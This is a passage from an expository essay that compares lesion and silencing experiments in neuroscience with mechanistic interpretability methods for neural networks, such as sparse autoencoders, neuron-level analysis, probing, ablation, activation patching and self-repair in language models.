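Silencing an area can also fail to reveal that it contributes to a behavior. Monkeys and people look around with saccades, which are quick jumps of the eyes. The frontal eye field, near the front of the brain, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can each trigger a saccade through its own connection to the circuits that move the eyes. Schiller, True and Conway (1979) reported in *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements* that monkeys that lost one area had only subtle problems, but monkeys that lost both could no longer control their saccades. In one test, described in MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements*, monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board. Those missing both areas still found and ate the apple, but they could not direct their eyes to the pieces.

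The table shows why removing one part at a time can miss such causes. It lists the results of removing part A, part B or both under three possible arrangements.

| Removed | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed | Neither part matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Behaviour occurs | Behaviour occurs | Behaviour occurs |
| A | Behaviour occurs | No behaviour | Behaviour occurs |
| B | Behaviour occurs | No behaviour | Behaviour occurs |
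| A and B | No behaviour | No behaviour | Behaviour occurs |

If either of two parts is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one at a time gives the same results as if neither mattered. Only removing both distinguishes the two cases. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

When both parts are active and each would be enough on its own, the effect is overdetermined. Removal experiments give the same results when one part is a backup that switches on only after the main part fails, like gene G₂ in the earlier example. The eye pathways don't fit either case exactly. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced the colliculus with an anaesthetic and stimulated the frontal eye field. If the frontal pathway were enough on its own, the stimulation should have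 triggered normal saccades. In about half the cases it triggered none, and in the rest the eyes' landing points varied more than usual. The surviving pathway apparently needs time to adjust after a lesion, so a monkey's recovery does not show that either pathway is enough in a healthy brain.

Even removing two structures together can mislead. The neuroscientist Mortimer Mishkin found that monkeys were only slightly worse at recognising objects after losing either the hippocampus or the amygdala, but much worse after losing both. This suggested that either structure could support recognition memory. But surgeons had to damage the nearby rhinal cortex to reach them. Later studies found that damaging the rhinal cortex alone impaired recognition, while destroying the hippocampus and amygdala with toxins that spared the cortex and the nerve fibres passing through the area did not.

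One half of the brain can also compensate when the other is silenced. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied mice that had to remember for about a second whether to lick left or right. During the wait, activity in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, predicted which way they would lick. When the researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere's premotor cortex, this activity disappeared, then quickly returned in a form that matched the planned lick. It did not return if they had silenced both hemispheres. Each hemisphere could also maintain the activity after the researchers cut the main connection between them. So each hemisphere can hold the plan and, if intact, restore it in the other. Timing probably matters, since *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* reports that silencing one hemisphere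 during the wait can bias mice towards licking on the silenced side. Artificial neural networks can also partly compensate for a removed part without further training.

Sometimes the task itself has another solution. Slonina and colleagues give the example of telling a rising tone from a falling one. Animals without a working auditory cortex do badly if both tones cover the same range of frequencies. They do much better if the ranges only partly overlap, because they can listen for the first or last frequency and ignore the direction.

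### Compensating genes and variable circuits

Geneticists have a similar problem with knockouts, animals with a disabled gene. Many knockouts look normal. Mice without myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, can exercise about as well as other mice, but they have denser capillaries in the heart and more red blood cells. The lack of an obvious defect does not mean myoglobin does nothing in ordinary mice.

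In 2015 Andrea Rossi and colleagues compared two ways of removing the effect of a zebrafish gene called *egfl7*. When they blocked the gene's RNA in growing embryos, the blood vessels developed badly, but fish with a mutation that disabled the gene mostly developed normally. The blocking molecule did much less harm to fish that already had the mutation, which suggests that toxicity did not cause most of the damage. Related genes had also become more active in the mutants, but not in the fish whose RNA was blocked. For *egfl7*, temporary interference therefore showed the gene's normal role more accurately than permanent loss did. The reverse was true for Nif, so neither method is always more reliable.

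Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) used the term degeneracy for the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. They distinguished it from strict redundancy, in which the parts are identical. A spare copy of a gene is redundant, while the frontal eye field and the colliculus are closer to degenerate. Exact copies tend to disappear in evolution because an animal can lose one without harm. Degenerate parts may last longer because each also does something the other cannot. Researchers can therefore detect degenerate parts by testing several behaviours, since removing one part may have no effect on the first behaviour tested but a clear effect on another.

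Eve Marder's laboratory has found degeneracy in a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, varying the strengths of connections and the mixtures of ion channels. Over 400,000 versions, about 2%, produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these had very different settings from one another. In real crabs, the conductances in the same identified neuron can also differ two- to fourfold between animals with similar rhythms. These differences can matter under stress, since rhythms that look alike at ordinary temperatures break down in different ways when the water gets too warm. Removing the same channel could therefore have different effects in different crabs, and the average effect might not describe any of them.

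A single animal can also produce the same behaviour in a new way. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently blocked the output of many inhibitory neurons in the HVC of zebra finches. The song was unrecognisable by the tenth day but had largely returned by about day 70. HVC's activity, recorded at night when the birds were not singing, was still well below normal. The activity that produces the song may have recovered more fully. Still, the return of a behaviour doesn't show that the circuit has returned to its old state.

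### "Necessary and sufficient"

Biologists often call a neuron or gene "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. They usually mean that silencing the neuron or gene stops the behaviour and activating it triggers the behaviour. The phrase has a stronger meaning in logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Cockneys, traditionally defined as everyone born within the sound of London's Bow Bells and nobody else. By this standard, a neuron would be necessary and sufficient only if the behaviour occurred whenever the neuron was active and never otherwise.

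Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued in 2018 that this misuse reflects mistakes in reasoning as well as wording. They propose "indispensable and inducing" instead for most cases, according to EASE's *The phrase “necessary and sufficient”* (2018). *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (Neurocritic, 2018) reports that only three "command neurons" (single cells that can start a whole behaviour) have met the strict standard, one each in the lobster, the sea slug *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

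Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that the criticism depends on a narrow meaning of the phrase. Most readers probably understand it as shorthand for two experiments, and no biologist thinks that a neuron can move a leg without muscles. But the shorthand leaves out the conditions that matter most in the cases above. Nif was indispensable to the song on the day of the injection but not two days after a lesion, so calling it "indispensable" would have misled readers just as much as calling it "necessary". A part can also be indispensable without being specific to the behaviour, just as a video game can depend on a transistor that isn't specific to that game.

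The philosopher J. L. Mackie's 1965 account of causes fits biology better. Mackie proposed that what we call a cause is often a needed part of a set of conditions that together are enough for the effect, although other sets would be enough too. For example, a short circuit can cause a house fire only if there is flammable material nearby, and the house could have burned down for other reasons. The frontal eye field is likewise a cause of saccades, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for them. *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, an essay in The Transmitter, recommends using silencing experiments to model how the whole system changes over time, instead of labeling its parts necessary or sufficient.

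### What can researchers conclude from silencing?

Comparing brief silencing with permanent loss narrows the possibilities, but more than one explanation usually remains.

| Brief silencing | After permanent loss | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Impairs the behaviour | Lasting deficit | The area makes a contribution that nothing else can replace, or both methods disturbed something else |
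| Impairs the behaviour | Recovery | Brief silencing disrupted another area, or another area took over after the loss |
| No effect | Lasting deficit | The lesion damaged other tissue, or the silencing was incomplete or too short |
| No effect | No deficit | The area plays no part, or something else can do the same job |

A claim based on silencing should therefore specify how much of the area the researchers silenced, for how long, and how soon afterwards they tested the animal. Further experiments can then separate the explanations that remain:

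- Recording from connected areas during the silencing can reveal disruption there, as it did in HVC.
- Returning to brief silencing after an animal has recovered helps to distinguish a permissive area from an instructive one.
- Silencing two candidates together can reveal a backup, provided that the method spares the tissue around them.
- Changing an area's activity by degrees tests whether it controls the details of the behaviour or only whether it occurs.

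Agreement between methods is most useful when they have different weaknesses. Adult finches babble after HVC is destroyed, but destroying it might also have disrupted other areas. Many HVC neurons fire at one precise moment in the song, but they might only be following a rhythm set elsewhere. Cooling HVC slows the song, but the cold might have spread to neighbouring tissue. None of these problems alone would explain all three results, so together the results make a strong case that HVC controls the song's timing. They are weaker evidence about how it does so, and the chain of neurons in Otchy and colleagues' model remains a hypothesis.

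## What are the parts of a neural network?

Otchy and colleagues could destroy Nif because anatomists had already distinguished it from the surrounding tissue. A transformer also has divisions, such as layers, attention heads and neurons. But engineers chose these divisions because networks built that way train well, and what a network learns may not match them. A mechanistic explanation needs parts, so researchers have to decide what counts as a part.

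### Systems that come apart, and systems that don't

In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described many complex systems as nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, temperatures even out within each room in hours, but between rooms they take days. We can therefore study each room over a few hours almost as if the others did not exist, and over several days we need only each room's average temperature.

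In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson treated near-decomposability as researchers' starting assumption and warned that it can be false. If the parts affect one another strongly enough, studying a part in isolation reveals little about what it does in the system. One of their examples was the small neural networks of the 1980s, which could perform a task although no single unit performed a recognisable step of it.

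Transformers also give some reason for this worry, because every layer reads from and adds to the same running vector. The network can still be nearly decomposable if most components write in directions that most others don't read from. But we have to look for those directions, because the engineers' diagram doesn't show them.

### Single cells and populations

Neuroscientists faced this choice earlier. In the 1960s Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain has "gnostic" cells, each of which recognises one familiar object, and researchers later found cells in monkeys that respond to faces. Other findings suggested that the unit was a population of cells. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues reported that cells in a monkey's motor cortex each respond to a wide range of reaching directions. One cell therefore indicates the direction of a reach only roughly, but a weighted sum over many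 cells predicted it well.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a more surprising result from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) could still decode the variables of a monkey's task from the population of neurons after excluding those that were individually selective for them. An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose a monkey sees a cup or a key and has to either recall it or recognise it. Cell A fires for the cup in both tasks. Cell B fires for the cup in the recall task and for the key in the recognition task. Each cell fires on half the trials of each task, so neither alone carries information about the task. But together they identify it, because both fire or both are silent during recall, and only one fires during recognition.

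Single cells may still be the right unit in some cases. *Neuron Interpretation* describes a 2005 study by Quiroga and colleagues, who found cells in the human medial temporal lobe that fired for one particular person, even when the pictures looked very different. Decoding a variable also does not show that the brain uses it. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, and they note that the study of artificial networks has developed similarly.

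### Neurons and attention heads

To find out what an artificial neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that excite it most and look for what they have in common. *Zoom In*'s curve detectors are good evidence that some neurons are meaningful parts. *Neuron Interpretation* gives another example from a network that generates pictures. Researchers found units associated with trees, and setting twenty of them to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels. They could also add doors by activating "door" units, but only where a door made sense, not in the sky.

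Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in InceptionV1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Anthropic (2023) concluded from them that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects earlier evidence. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. In 2020 Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model each fired on 3.6 recognisable patterns on average.

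Attention heads are also parts of the architecture, and we can see where a head reads from by plotting its attention weights. For example, an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". Such patterns are easy to recognise, and researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes. But a head moves a whole vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and the attention weights don't show which information that vector carries.

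The running vector has no obvious parts. We could rotate it, and rotate every weight matrix that writes to it or reads from it to match, and (leaving aside some rescaling) the network would compute exactly the same outputs. The vector's individual coordinates therefore have no special status. Individual neurons are different because the network applies a non-linear step to each one separately, so rotating their activations would change the result.

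### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property of the input. If each neuron stood for one property, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 properties, which seems far too few for a language model.

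Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can give them three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). The three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become readings of 1, 0 and 0, so all three are correct. If the first two features are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These show which features are present but give only half their actual strength. If all three features are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

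The arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each is present independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on only about 0.03%, so the network can represent a third feature with little interference. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks that learned arrangements of this kind, including one with five features at the corners of a pentagon. In our example, every feature affects the first neuron, so someone who studied only that neuron would find it responding to unrelated things. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

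### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the directions from the activations. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. It converts an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z₁, …, zₖ, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild x from fixed directions d₁, …, dₖ:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

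Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the z's to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty that pushes most of the z's to zero. The directions are fixed at length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the z's smaller. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the directions as a dictionary of features and the z's as the disentangled view of the input that researchers hope to interpret.

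The example above shows how the penalty can lead to the right dictionary. When only the second feature is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three true directions rebuilds this vector with a single z of 1. A dictionary whose directions run along the two neurons' axes needs two z's, 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. Both rebuild the vector without error, but the true directions have the lower penalty.

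Sparse autoencoders have produced many features that are easier to interpret than neurons, including in large models. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified it, the model turned almost any conversation to the bridge.

### Are these features the true parts?

The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to find features the network doesn't have. Suppose the first two features often occur together. The true dictionary then needs two z's of 1 to rebuild (0.5, 0.87), for a penalty of 2. A larger dictionary could include a direction for the combination, which reduces the penalty to 1. The autoencoder would then list the combination as a feature, although the network has only three features by construction. The features it finds therefore depend partly on how large we make the dictionary.

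Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. The larger ones contained some features the smaller ones had missed, and finer versions of features the smaller ones already had. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first, and it split features further, for example dividing a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So small dictionaries are incomplete, and the entries in large ones are not basic units.

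Autoencoders of the same size can still learn different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and changed only the random starting values. Only about 30% of the features were shared across runs.

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretable features are evidence that a network has learned anything. They applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, and automated tests rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network is a computational null, a comparison system that we know lacks the learned mechanism. It still passes on much information about its input, so a feature that responds to one particular word may reflect the text rather than anything the network does with it. This does not make every feature from a trained model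 spurious. The bridge feature, for example, also had the expected effect on the output, which can't be inferred from a good interpretability score alone.

The autoencoder also leaves out part of the activations it reconstructs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that even with the best autoencoders of the time, replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The part left out could be noise, or it could be a part of the computation that does not fit the assumption of sparse directions.

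### Parts with more than one dimension

Some properties take more than one dimension to represent. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two. A circle suits calculations such as finding the day five days after Friday, because the count has to continue from Sunday to Monday. An autoencoder can represent the circle with seven separate directions, one for each day, but then no single direction shows the order of the days, which the calculation depends on.

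In such cases the better candidate for a part is a subspace, meaning all the vectors we can make by mixing a few directions. Researchers look for subspaces by finding the directions in which activations vary most, or by grouping features that tend to occur together. Subspaces may also be more reproducible than individual features. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual features varied between separately trained autoencoders while the subspaces they occupied stayed much the same. But a subspace leaves more to explain. The entire activation space is itself a perfectly reproducible subspace, but calling it a part would mean giving up on decomposition.

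### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's neurons describe its computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. But the claim drew wide attention only in October, with Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked on *Zoom In* and thinks the team misread its own evidence.

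*Zoom In* showed a car detector whose output spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata had interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the well-known neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation, which is that it responds to a V shape found in both.

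Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would predict. When a neuron's inputs look unrelated, Cammarata often finds a connection in the neuron's history. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

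For language models, the evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in many current models can have strongly negative as well as positive activations, so the audit counted each sign separately, as a "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. This is a serious limitation, because a determined interpreter can find a link between most pairs of things, and someone who had not watched the neuron develop might have counted "do it yourself" as a second job.

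In the follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on such judgements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only these descriptions, another model distinguished text that makes a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since even a vague description such as "ships" would pass. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons really are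 polysemantic.

Their sparsity figures come from one model and leave out a block of neurons that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow an explanation with 286,000 active parts for each token. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that about a hundred neurons can be enough for one narrow grammatical task, because reproducing everything a model does takes many more parts than explaining one behaviour.

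### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, carried out their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and approached neurons from the other end. Most earlier studies asked what makes a neuron fire. But whatever the reason, a neuron in a transformer can add only one thing to the running vector:

contribution = a × w

where a is its activation and w is a vector that training has fixed. They translated these vectors into words with a tool called the J-lens, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

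One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases the neuron adds "John", a connection that an automated description of when the neuron fires did not reveal. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A fact depends on many neurons, which generally stand for concepts related to it.

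The 1% figure measures only what a neuron adds on one occasion, so a neuron could still do different jobs on different occasions. The figure also relies on the J-lens, which can only find concepts that correspond to words. The John neuron counts as a single part only if we define parts by their output. It still has two triggers, and we would have to trace both to explain why it fired.

Even if the neurons are clean, there could be superposition elsewhere in the network. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons in its 32 layers, all writing to a running vector of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to share directions in the running vector, where dimensions are scarce, but not among the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, the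 two programmes are studying different parts of the network, and each may be roughly right about the part it studies.

Critics doubt that any of this amounts to understanding a model. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since researchers could label nearly every part of a model without knowing how the parts work together.

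### Discovered or chosen?

Much of this dispute assumes that a network has one correct set of parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts. On this view, it is not a failure that larger autoencoders split features into finer ones, and researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what a network does.

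This seems right about features that split, but less so about features that differ between runs. "Scientist" and "Einstein" can both be parts at different levels, just as a cell and its ion channels are. But when two runs with the same settings give mostly different lists of features, the lists are not obviously at different levels, and no difference of purpose explains why we got one list rather than the other. Appealing to purposes doesn't help with Heap's random networks either, because a pattern in the text isn't something the network learned, whatever our purpose. In Simon's building, whether we treat the room or the cubicle as the unit depends on whether we care about days or hours, but the location of the walls doesn't depend on our purposes.

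We can partly measure how much purposes matter. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with trained tools on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Someone who knows what to look for and has examples of it may therefore do better with a trained direction. An auditor searching for a hidden behaviour has no such examples, but can still use neurons because they don't require any.

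## What do interventions inside a neural network show?

The inputs that excite a neuron suggest what it does, but not whether the network relies on it. To find out, researchers change something inside the network and see how the output responds. They can remove a part (ablation) or replace its activation with one from another run (activation patching). Many claims about networks rely instead on probing, which does not change the network.

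### Probing

Suppose we want to know whether a layer of a language model contains information about whether a film review is favourable.

1. Run the model on a few thousand labelled reviews and record the layer's activations for each one as a vector a.
2. Train a simple classifier on them, usually by finding weights w and a constant b such that w · a + b is positive for favourable reviews and negative for the rest.
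3. Test the classifier on reviews it has not seen.

If this probe gets 92% of the new reviews right, the label is decodable from that layer. Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the method's most productive years, when researchers catalogued the grammatical and other information they could decode from networks.

A network may not use a property that a probe can decode from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss two studies that give reason for caution. Hewitt and Liang found that probes could learn random labels, so a high score may reflect what the probe has memorised. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the property. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe even predicted the sentiment of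 film reviews better than chance from a BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing.

### Ablation

Researchers who ablate part of a network must choose what to put in its place. The simplest option is zero, but zero isn't always neutral. If a neuron's activation is always close to 5, later parts may rely on that constant, and 0 is a signal they have never received. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set but keeps what is constant. Resample ablation uses the part's activation from another input picked at random. Each replacement is a value that occurs in practice, but results vary with the input picked, so researchers average over several.

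The reference set determines what a mean ablation removes. If every sentence in the set repeats a name, the average still carries the information that some name occurs twice. Removing that information too requires a set that includes sentences in which no name repeats.

### Activation patching

Patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John".

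1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one part's activation with the stored one, and let everything after it compute as usual.

We can measure the output as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". These scores, called logits, are logarithmic, so a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John". Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 with the patch. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

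(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.5

A result of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. The results for different parts need not add up to 1, so a result of 0.5 does not mean that a part accounts for half of the effect. Patching also cannot detect parts that do the same thing on both prompts, such as any that register that the next word should be a name.

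Patching one part's clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that part carries enough information to restore the answer. Patching its corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two attention heads can supply the needed information alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the answer needs both heads, restoring one has little effect, but corrupting one removes the answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to patch in both directions.

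### A circuit for choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of these methods. It studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference in favour of the right name averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The model can still fail to give the right name, because some third word can score higher. Its accuracy was 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the model's mistakes on this task.

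Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, to work backwards from the model's output. They first found the heads that affect that output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. They ended with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word |
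| Duplicate token | At the second "John", looks back to the first and signals its position |
| Induction | Sends a similar signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
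| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The evidence for each class combines interventions with other tests. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to the right name. The researchers also calculated what these heads would write if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the four S-inhibition heads shifted the name movers' attention back towards the repeated name.

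The researchers also tested what information the S-inhibition heads receive. They patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from sentences in which the names were in different positions. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Patching in activations from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore seem to pass on where the repeated name was, rather than which name it was.

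Wang and colleagues then removed all the name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They picked the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, while others had attended to both names equally or to "John".

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's mean output. The logit difference stayed at 87% of its original value. But they left the neurons intact, and removing all neurons after the first layer made the task impossible, so the circuit leaves out something the model needs.

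They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should have similar effects if the circuit contains everything that matters. Removing random sets of heads did have similar effects, but a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is good evidence about how the model normally completes these sentences, but it does not include everything in the model that can complete them.

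The circuit did yield a useful prediction. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should lead it to choose the wrong one more often. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John, the wrong name, instead lowered the rate from 0.7% to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

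### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a network make up for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

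The researchers distinguish a part's direct effect, which is what it adds to the answer's score with everything else held fixed, from its total effect, which also includes the responses of later parts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although ablating an important part would be expected to damage later parts and make the total effect larger. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, for example, the attention layer two layers later contributed more than before. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

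In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single heads and on ordinary text. They measure self-repair as the change in the right word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Possibly 30% of self-repair comes from the final normalization step, which most analyses ignore. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the division makes every other contribution larger. Suppose that the right word scores 15, that the head supplies 0.5 of this, and that the rescaling raises the remaining contributions by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other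 part of the network has changed its behavior.

Self-repair also varies widely from one word to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeds the head's contribution, so the prediction improves when the head is removed. An average over many prompts can therefore hide opposite effects on individual ones.

A more recent finding suggests that some apparent repair is normal behaviour. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network partly reverses what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, less strongly. If a layer adds 1 to a score and the next subtracts 0.3 in response, removing the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the score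 falls by only 0.7. This would count as self-repair of 0.3, even though no other part of the network has taken over the removed layer's work.

This cannot explain the backup name movers, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that keep working when parts fail. But nobody has established why networks have backups for damage that never occurs in normal use.

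### How ablation differs from silencing a brain area

McGrath and colleagues compare ablation to standard methods in neuroscience. Unlike a brain, a frozen network cannot rewire or relearn after an ablation, because its weights do not change during the experiment and each run starts afresh. Any backup for the ablated part therefore has to act within a single run. Researchers can also hold every other part at its normal value to isolate a direct effect, which nobody can do in a living brain.

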